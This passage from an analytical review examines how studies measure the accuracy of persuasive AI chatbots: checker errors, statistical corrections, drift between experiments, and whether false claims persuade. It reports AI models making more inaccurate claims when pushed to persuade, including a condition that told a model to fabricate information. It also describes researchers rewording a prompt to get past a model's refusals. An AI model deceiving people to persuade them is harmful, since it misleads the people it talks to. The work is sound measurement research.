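Suppose the model rates 78% of all claims accurate. In a random sample of 200, people rate 162 claims accurate (81%) and the model rates 158 accurate (79%). The model's figure is 2 points too low on the sample, so the corrected figure for all claims is 80%.

The method also works for mean scores. If the fact-checkers' scores on the sample were 4 points lower on average than the model's, the researchers would subtract 4 points from the model's overall mean. The formula with *s* and *t* can't do this directly because it needs a yes-or-no verdict for each claim.

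With the original method, a poor model can make the estimate less precise than one based on the people's verdicts alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by applying only part of the correction when the model's verdicts are less reliable. In the version Fiedler describes, the estimate is the people's share plus a fraction of the difference between the model's share on all claims and its share on the sample. If the model's verdicts were worthless, the best fraction would be zero, and the estimate would equal the people's share.

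The table compares the methods for the checker in the example. It assumes that the true share is 80%, that people check 200 randomly chosen claims, and that the model checks a very large number. The margins are for a 95% interval and come from standard formulas that treat the claims as independent.

| Method | Margin of error (points) |
|---|---|
| Ignore the model and use only the 200 human verdicts | ±5.5 |
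| Estimate *s* and *t* from the 200 claims and invert the formula | ±7.8 |
| Correct by the average difference | ±5.2 |
| Correct by the best fraction | ±4.5 |

The model's several hundred thousand verdicts reduce the margin surprisingly little, from 5.5 points to 4.5 with the best method. Inverting the formula is less precise than ignoring the model. Lee and colleagues found something similar with real data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two AI answers. None of the seven judges they tested there was good enough for the formula to improve on human verdicts alone, though a weaker judge was good enough on an easier benchmark.

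The formula's one advantage is that its error rates can carry over to a new set of claims with a different mix of true and false ones, as long as the checker handles each kind of claim the same way in both sets. Lee and colleagues show in a simulation that correcting by the average difference fails when the mix changes. This matters for anyone reusing an old validation sample, but a research team with its own transcripts can draw a fresh random sample from them.

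The sampling method has to match the figure being corrected. Drawing claims at random from the full list estimates the share over all claims. To correct a share that weights each conversation equally, researchers should draw conversations at random and then one claim from each.

Allen and colleagues allowed their fact-checkers 30 minutes per item. At that rate, one person would need 100 hours to check 200 claims. A large study could manage that, and the check would show roughly how many points too high or too low the headline figure is.

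Fiedler recommends that researchers say whether a figure is raw or corrected, describe the human-checked sample, give the checker's error rates, and explain which sources of uncertainty its interval covers. In those terms, the accuracy figures from Hackenburg and colleagues and from Lin and colleagues are raw, and their intervals don't account for the checker's errors.

### Claims from the same conversation

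The margins in the table also assume that claims are independent, but claims from one conversation usually aren't, because they concern the same issue and often build on one another. If the AI misdescribes a study in its second message, it may cite that study again in its fourth.

A standard formula shows how much this matters. If each conversation contributes *m* claims, and the correlation between two claims from the same conversation is ρ, then *n* claims carry about as much information as

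*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. Take 200 claims from 40 conversations, five from each, with a correlation of 0.3. They are worth about 91 independent claims, and the margin for human verdicts alone grows from 5.5 points to about 8. With 25 claims per conversation the same 200 would be worth only 24. The 0.3 is an assumption, but researchers could estimate the real value from their own scores.

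If the 128 claims in Costello and colleagues' study of conspiracy beliefs came from 11 conversations, the same correlation of 0.3 would make them equivalent to about 30 independent claims. Finding no false claims among them would then rule out only error rates above about 9 or 10%, compared with 2.3% if all 128 were independent.

Hackenburg and colleagues calculated one share per conversation and then averaged the shares, which avoids counting claims from the same conversation as independent. But conversations can also resemble one another. Their first set of about 22,000 conversations covered only ten political issues. If a model had learned a wrong figure about one of those issues, it could have repeated it to hundreds of people. The standard errors are calculated as if these conversations were independent, so they understate how much the accuracy figures might change with ten different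 issues. The later experiments drew on 697 issues, which makes the problem much smaller.

One remedy is the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by recalculating a result many times on data redrawn at random from the original. Fiedler advises redrawing the unit that matches the study's design, although his paper doesn't deal with dependent inputs such as these. To measure accuracy in conversations, researchers could redraw whole issues, each with all its conversations and claims, so that all repetitions of a false figure told to hundreds of participants enter or leave the calculation together.

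## How much of the reported persuasion–accuracy tradeoff depends on the measurement?

The persuasion–accuracy tradeoff is a difference between accuracy figures, such as those for an AI with ordinary instructions and for the same AI instructed to be more persuasive. If the checker makes mistakes at the same rates on both sets of claims, the measured difference will be smaller than the real one, but the mistakes can't create a difference where none exists. The tradeoff is in doubt only if the checker is stricter with one set, or if the two sets were checked under different conditions.

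Hackenburg and colleagues report that the instructions and training methods that made AI more persuasive "systematically decreased factual accuracy". They base this on several comparisons, and the accuracy differences in these comparisons vary a lot in size and are not all in the same direction.

### The comparisons

The instruction to argue with facts and evidence persuaded people most. Averaged over the three experiments, it moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling the model to be as persuasive as possible. It also lowered the share of claims that the checker rated accurate, from 78% under the other instructions to 62% for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o. For GPT-4.5, the share fell from 70% to 56% in the second experiment and from 82% to 72% in the third. The drop was significantly smaller for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

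The other comparisons concern training. In reward modelling, a second model picks the most persuasive of several candidate replies. In supervised fine-tuning, researchers train a model further on examples, here about 9,000 persuasive conversations from the first experiment. OpenAI's own further training presumably accounts for most of the difference between the two versions of GPT-4o.

| Change | Persuasive effect (points) | Accuracy share (points) |
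|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version instead of August 2024 version | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Reward modelling, Llama models | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Reward modelling, commercial models in the third experiment | +0.8 | −0.3 (could be chance) |
| Supervised fine-tuning, Llama models | +0.3 (could be chance) | +4.9 |

The amount of accuracy lost per point of persuasion gained varies widely. The newer GPT-4o lost about 3.6 points, whereas the Llama models lost about one with reward modelling. At that lower rate, the commercial models' 0.8-point gain in persuasion would come with a loss of about 0.8 points of accuracy. The 95% interval for their change in accuracy runs from a loss of 1.1 points to a gain of 0.5, so it is consistent with a small tradeoff or none.

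Supervised fine-tuning made the Llama models more accurate but did not clearly change how persuasive they were. Among the models that the researchers had trained for conversation in the same way, larger ones were both more accurate and more persuasive, and a tenfold increase in pretraining compute added about 1.8 points of persuasion.

Comparing whole models gives a mixed picture too. The table shows models without reward modelling or fine-tuning for persuasion.

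| Experiment | Model | Persuasive effect (points) | Accuracy share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | GPT-4.5 | 11.4 | 70% |
| Second | GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 8.5 | 80% |
| Second | GPT-3.5 | 8.5 | 83% |
| Second | Llama-3.1-8B | 5.9 | 71% |
| Third | GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 11.8 | about 76% |
| Third | GPT-4.5 | 10.5 | 81% |
| Third | Grok-3 | 9.1 | 69% |
| Third | GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 8.6 | 89% |

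Among the three OpenAI models in the third experiment, the more persuasive a model was, the less accurate it was. Grok-3 doesn't fit this pattern, since it was the least accurate of the four models but only slightly more persuasive than the older GPT-4o. In the second experiment, the small Llama model was about as inaccurate as GPT-4.5 but half as persuasive. An AI can evidently be inaccurate without being more persuasive. The tradeoff therefore applies to particular methods, mainly the facts instruction and whatever OpenAI did to GPT-4o, and not to persuasive models in general.

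### Counting false claims

Hackenburg and colleagues used a statistical model to identify the 500 conversations they expected to be most persuasive, which show the effect of combining the methods that worked. The model made each prediction from other parts of the data, so it couldn't favour conversations that were persuasive by luck. These conversations moved opinion by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 on average.

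| Per conversation | Most persuasive conditions | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 22.5 | 5.6 |
| Share rated inaccurate | 30% | 16% |
| Inaccurate claims | about 6.8 | about 0.9 |
| Accurate claims | about 15.8 | about 4.7 |

In the most persuasive conditions, the number of inaccurate claims rose more than sevenfold, but their share only roughly doubled because the number of accurate claims also more than tripled. About six of the roughly 17 additional claims were inaccurate, a rate of 35%, which is much higher than the 16% average.

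Each figure in the last two rows is an average count multiplied by an average share, which only approximates a direct count. Conversations with many claims tend to have a higher inaccurate share, so the true average number of inaccurate claims is probably somewhat above 0.9.

Differences between the experiments also explain part of the sevenfold increase. Averaged over the eight instructions, the AI made 9.3 claims per conversation in the third experiment, about 5.0 in the second and about 3.0 in the later part of the first. The average of 5.6 combines all of these. The 500 selected conversations must have come largely from the third experiment, because the AI averaged 21.8 claims under the facts instruction there and fewer than 10 in the other two experiments.

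The average conversation in the third experiment is therefore a fairer baseline. Judging by the four models' accuracy shares, about a fifth of its claims were inaccurate, or 1.9 of 9.3. The most persuasive conditions still produced three to four times as many inaccurate claims as that average conversation.

This increase doesn't depend much on the checker. Even if the checker was too harsh on the persuasive conditions and their true inaccurate share was only 16%, the same as the average, they would still contain 3.6 inaccurate claims per conversation instead of 0.9, because the AI makes four times as many claims in them.

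### A checker that is stricter in one condition

The gap in accuracy shares depends more on the measurement. Suppose two AIs each make 1,000 claims, 800 of them true. The checker rejects 80% of each AI's false claims. It accepts 95% of the first AI's true claims but only 85% of the second's, because those are more obscure and it can't always find evidence for them.

| | First AI | Second AI |
|---|---|---|
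| True claims that pass | 760 | 680 |
| False claims that pass | 40 | 40 |
| Accuracy share | 80% | 72% |

The checker reports a gap of 8 points between two equally accurate AIs.

The facts instruction makes obscure claims more likely because it tells the AI to "focus on NEW information that they are unlikely to be aware of" and to cite specific studies. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) gives the full text of the instruction, which its experiment reused word for word. An unfamiliar finding from a named study is harder to confirm with a web search than a well-known statistic. But the instruction never tells the AI to be accurate, so it may well lead to invented studies too.

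We can calculate how unevenly the checker would have to treat the two sides to produce each reported gap by itself. If 80% of each side's claims are true, the gap in measured accuracy is 0.8 times the difference between the rates at which the checker passes each side's true claims.

| Comparison | Reported gap (points) | Difference in pass rates needed (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama models, with and without reward modelling | 2.2 | 3 |
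| GPT-4.5 in the third experiment, facts instruction and others | 10 | 13 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 and August 2024 versions | 12.5 | 16 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version, facts instruction and others | 16 | 20 |

Reward modelling could easily have caused a 3-point difference in the checker's pass rate for true claims by favouring replies with slightly more unusual facts, so the 2.2-point drop is weak evidence that the Llama models told more falsehoods. A 20-point difference is much less plausible, because the checker would have had to pass, for example, 95% of true claims under the other instructions and only 75% under the facts instruction. Some of the 16-point gap could still come from the checker, so the true drop might be 8 or 10 points.

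GPT-4o's mean accuracy score fell by 10.4 points while its share of accurate claims fell by 12.5 percentage points, which suggests that the checker gave most of the additional failing claims very low scores. If the checker had failed many true claims merely because it couldn't find evidence, one might expect it to give them scores in the middle of the scale, say 40. Passing claims probably score about 93 on average, so each claim that moved from passing to 40 would lose 53 points, and the mean would have fallen by only about 6.6 points.

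This is moderate evidence that the checker found those claims to be wrong, but a model checker may also give a very low score to a claim it can't verify, as Lin and colleagues' checker seems to have done.

Uneven checking could also explain part of the 4.9-point accuracy gain from supervised fine-tuning. The training conversations came from the first experiment, in which GPT-4o conducted a large share of the conversations. The fine-tuned Llama models may have learned to make safer claims, as GPT-4o does, which would be a real improvement. But they may also have learned GPT-4o's phrasing, and versions of GPT-4o both extracted and checked the claims. If GPT-4o is more lenient with text that resembles its own, some of the gain would come from that resemblance.

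Facts don't always lower accuracy scores, though. Lin and colleagues' Canadian chatbots scored about 5 points lower when told to avoid facts, but those scores were for whole messages instead of single claims. A message with few facts can lose points for one-sidedness when scored as a whole, while a method that extracts claims would give it no score.

Hackenburg and colleagues' validation can't settle whether the checker was equally strict across messages, since every message in it came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. They could still learn something from the existing scores. They chose messages with between 0 and 10 claims, spread evenly, so they could compare the checker's scores with the professionals' scores separately for messages with few and many claims. If the checker were stricter than the professionals only on messages with many claims, part of the drop in accuracy under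 the facts instruction would be an artefact of the measurement.

To test the largest gaps directly, professionals would need to rate about 100 messages from each side. A gap one fifth as large requires 25 times as many, so testing the 2.2-point gap from reward modelling would take thousands per side.

### Accuracy that rose between experiments

The accuracy shares of GPT-4.5 and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o were 9 to 11 points higher in the third experiment than in the second, though the third began only a week after the second ended. Hackenburg and colleagues report GPT-4.5's results from both experiments without explaining the change.

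Outdated figures can't explain a rise of 9 to 11 points. The second experiment ran from 7 March to 10 April 2025 and the third from 17 April to 9 May, and the checking took place between 1 April and 18 May. The longest possible delay between a conversation and its check was therefore about ten weeks in the second experiment and about four and a half in the third, and few political facts change that quickly.

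An unannounced change to the persuading models is also unlikely, at least for GPT-4o. Both experiments used the August 2024 version, and OpenAI's dated versions are meant to stay the same. The two models improved by similar amounts at the same time, which suggests a shared cause. The most obvious candidates are the GPT-4o model that extracted the claims and the search model that checked them, either of which could have behaved differently on the two batches. The search results may also have changed, but none of these explanations is established.

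Persuasion changed much less than accuracy between the second and third experiments. GPT-4o's effect went from 8.5 to 8.6 points, and GPT-4.5's went from 11.4 to 10.5, a difference that could be chance. If the rise in accuracy was real, two models became much more accurate with almost no loss of persuasion. Otherwise, something in the measurement shifted the accuracy scores by about 10 points, which is nearly as much as the difference between the two versions of GPT-4o.

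The comparisons within each experiment were much more stable. GPT-4.5 was about 10 points less accurate than the older GPT-4o in the second experiment and 8 points less accurate in the third. The facts instruction lowered GPT-4.5's accuracy by 14 points in the second experiment and 10 in the third. Whatever raised the scores seems to have raised them in all conditions, so the drift matters little for the tradeoff.

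This is a bigger problem for comparisons across experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues note that Grok-3, which they tested only in the third experiment, was about as accurate as much smaller models. Grok-3's 69% is close to Llama-3.1-8B's 71%, but the Llama figure comes from the second experiment. If Llama had been tested under the third experiment's more favourable conditions and its share had risen by 9 or 10 points, Grok-3 would have been clearly less accurate.

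The estimate for the most persuasive conditions also compares results from different experiments, but here that probably made the gap between 30% and 16% narrower than it would have been within a single experiment. Most of the 500 conversations seem to come from the third experiment, in which accuracy scores were higher, while the average they were compared with includes the earlier experiments.

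In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, the problem spans more than a year. They had a chatbot running on gpt-5.6-terra, a 2026 OpenAI model, talk to 1,500 British adults, then extracted and checked its claims with Hackenburg and colleagues' procedure. They kept the same prompts, models and scoring rules but ran the checks on 1 August 2026, using the web as it was that day. They warn that differences between the two studies may partly reflect changes in what was available online. A gap between their chatbot's accuracy and the 62% for GPT-4o therefore wouldn't by itself show that newer chatbots are more or less truthful.

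Claim counts are also hard to compare. The extractor found 12,681 claims in 6,324 messages, or 2.0 per message. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr describe this as about 2.9 times the 0.7 in the original study, but that 0.7 is an average over eight instructions, while their chatbot always had the facts instruction. Under that instruction alone, Hackenburg and colleagues' figures imply roughly one claim per message in the first two experiments and three in the third, so the newer chatbot's 2.0 falls within that range.

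To measure drift in the checker, researchers could keep a few hundred claims from each study and rerun it on all of them on the same day. If the second experiment's claims still scored about 10 points below the third's, the gap could not be due to when the checker was run.

### Do false claims persuade better than true ones?

Even if persuasive AIs do make more false claims, those claims may not be what persuades people. An AI asked for as many facts as possible may run out of facts it can state accurately. The false claims would then be a byproduct, and a better-informed AI could be just as persuasive without them.

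Hackenburg and colleagues favour this explanation and offer two pieces of evidence. First, compared with the ordinary facts instruction, telling Llama-3.1-405B to use fabricated information raised the share of inaccurate claims by 2.5 points, while persuasion fell by 0.7 points, a change that could be due to chance.

That experiment was too weak to answer the question, because the instruction barely changed the AI's accuracy. Conversations under the facts instruction averaged about nine claims in the second experiment, so a 2.5-point drop in accuracy is roughly one more false claim in every four conversations. In the same data, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Even if a false claim were twice as persuasive as a true one, the fabricating AI would have gained less than 0.1 points, too little to detect when the 95% interval for the change in persuasion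 runs from about −1.7 to +0.3.

The other evidence is a regression across all the randomised conditions, which predicts the average change in opinion from the total number of claims and the number of inaccurate claims. Holding the total constant shows whether a condition with eight false claims out of 20 persuades people more than one with four false claims out of 20. The researchers found no significant positive effect of inaccurate claims in any of the experiments.

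If false claims have no additional effect once the total number of claims is fixed, a false claim persuades people about as well as a true one, so avoiding false claims doesn't make an AI more persuasive. In the most persuasive conditions, the six additional false claims could still account for nearly 2 of the 6.5 points of additional persuasion, at 0.3 points each. Replacing them with true claims wouldn't make the AI less persuasive, but leaving them out might.

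The regression is also imprecise because the facts instruction increases both numbers, so few conditions have many claims and few falsehoods. The checker's mistakes add noise to the count of inaccurate claims, which usually pushes an estimated effect towards zero. The result is consistent with false claims being no more persuasive than true ones, but it can't rule out a modest advantage for false claims.

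The figure of 0.3 points per claim also deserves some caution, because the kind of claim evidently matters as well as the number. In the third experiment, an AI that told people how many others agreed with the policy made 12.0 claims per conversation, nearly three times as many as the AI told only to be persuasive, but moved opinion by 0.9 points less.

### Experts and an AI at human speed

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tests the role of accuracy on a larger scale. In four experiments, AI models and human persuaders held text conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included random survey participants, professional fundraisers and champion debaters. AI out-persuaded every group. In the first experiment, it beat the debaters by 4.6 points, even though they had chosen the issues and prepared for them.

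The researchers counted and checked the claims with the same kind of procedure as in the earlier study. Across 13 conditions, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion (R² = 0.89), while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%. They take this as a sign that persuasion depends on the number of claims, whether or not the claims are true.

The checker's errors could produce the same pattern even if only accurate claims persuaded people. Only the count of accurate claims depends on the checker's thousands of verdicts. If the checker is harsher on some models than on others, that count will be noisier and will predict persuasion less well for that reason alone. The difference between 89% and 75% is also not very large with 13 conditions.

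Two other results support the same conclusion as the 89%. Accurate and inaccurate claims had about equally strong links to persuasion, and the share of inaccurate claims was almost unrelated to participants' feeling that their partner had "lied or made things up" (*r* = 0.05). These results suggest that people can't tell when claims are inaccurate, but a noisy checker would weaken this evidence too. At plausible error rates, more than a third of the claims that a checker marks as inaccurate are true, so participants would have had no inaccuracy to notice in them.

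In one condition, the researchers slowed some of the AIs to the debaters' writing speed and limited their messages to about the same length. Claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and persuasion fell by 4.2 points. That is about 0.17 points for each claim lost, roughly half the rate in the earlier study, though the shorter and slower messages may have reduced persuasion in other ways.

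The slowed AI was as persuasive as a group of debaters who had practised for two sessions against the AI that beat them. The debaters had increased their claims by about 1.6, or 54%, which implies that they made between four and five claims per conversation. The slowed AI made more than twice as many but was no more persuasive. The number of claims strongly predicts persuasiveness across these conditions, but it can't be the only factor.

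Accuracy varied widely between the AI models. Some were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. An AI persuader is therefore not necessarily less truthful than a human one, although the more accurate models may not have been the most persuasive.

### Persuasion without a change in claims

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment shows that persuasion can fall by half even when the AI doesn't change. All 1,500 participants talked with the same chatbot. Some saw no label, some saw a label saying their partner was an AI, and some also learned that it had instructions to change their opinion and saw those instructions. The server never received participants' group assignments, so the chatbot couldn't treat the groups differently.

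Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points without a label, 13.1 points with the AI label, and only 6.3 points with the full disclosure. These are before-to-after changes, not measured against a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The chatbot's accuracy could differ between the groups only through what participants wrote and how long they stayed. People who saw the full disclosure sent slightly more messages than the unlabelled group (3.4 on average versus 3.0), so leaving early didn't cause them to hear less.

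The persuasive effect therefore depends on the audience as well as on the message. This makes it harder to estimate how much persuasiveness a chatbot loses by being more accurate. If a company trained its chatbot to be more accurate and also labelled it as persuasive, a fall in persuasion could come entirely from the label.

Refusals can create a different kind of tradeoff. Before the experiment, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested the chatbot's opening message on each issue. When asked to argue for a flat tax that would raise taxes for people on low incomes, the model declined in 5 of 10 test runs and offered a neutral comparison instead. After they reworded the proposal, the model argued for it in all 10 new runs. In the experiment, the model declined in only five conversations.

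If they had kept the original wording, some conversations would have contained a balanced overview instead of an argument, and these would probably have been less persuasive and more accurate. Persuasion and accuracy would then seem to trade off across all conversations, even if the model was equally accurate whenever it argued. Studies that compare models with different refusal rates could have the same problem on a larger scale. Reporting the refusal rate for each condition would reveal it.

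### Asking for accuracy

The most direct way to measure how much persuasion a model loses by being accurate is to require accuracy. Two groups would talk with the same model under the same facts instruction, but for one group the instruction would also limit the AI to claims it can support with a reliable source. If both groups were equally persuaded, the falsehoods in the other group would be a byproduct of the facts instruction and not a source of its persuasiveness.

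Researchers would have to check whether the AI followed the instruction to be truthful, which might change accuracy as little as the instruction to fabricate did. Otherwise, they could easily mistake an ineffective instruction for proof that greater accuracy doesn't make messages less persuasive. Professional fact-checkers should therefore rate a sample of claims from both groups without knowing which group each claim came from.

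The researchers would also need to compare the number of claims, because an AI restricted to well-supported facts will probably make fewer. If it made 10 claims instead of 20 and persuaded people less, the loss could come from making fewer claims rather than from leaving out false ones. The researchers could test this by adding a third group whose AI makes 10 claims without the accuracy requirement. If the two AIs that made 10 claims were equally persuasive, the requirement would have reduced persuasion only by reducing the number of claims.

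### Which findings hold up

The published findings differ in how well they withstand an uneven checker and a drift between experiments.

| Finding | If the checker is stricter in one condition | If scores drift between experiments |
|---|---|---|
| The facts instruction lowers accuracy for GPT-4.5 and the newer GPT-4o | The direction probably holds, but the size is uncertain | Holds, because GPT-4.5's share fell in both experiments |
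| The newer GPT-4o is less accurate than the older one | The direction probably holds, but the size is uncertain | Holds, because both took part in the same experiment |
| Reward modelling makes Llama models less accurate | Could disappear completely | Holds, because the comparison is within one experiment |
| Supervised fine-tuning makes Llama models more accurate | Could shrink or disappear if the checker favours text like GPT-4o's | Holds, because the comparison is within one experiment |
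| The most persuasive conditions contain many more false claims | Holds, with about four times as many even at equal error rates | Holds, though part of the sevenfold increase comes from comparing different experiments |

The evidence that false claims are a byproduct is weaker than the evidence for any of the larger differences in accuracy. The fabrication condition hardly changed how much the AI fabricated, and the regression relies on the checker's count of false claims. Both results fit the byproduct explanation, but they would look much the same if false claims were slightly more persuasive than true ones.
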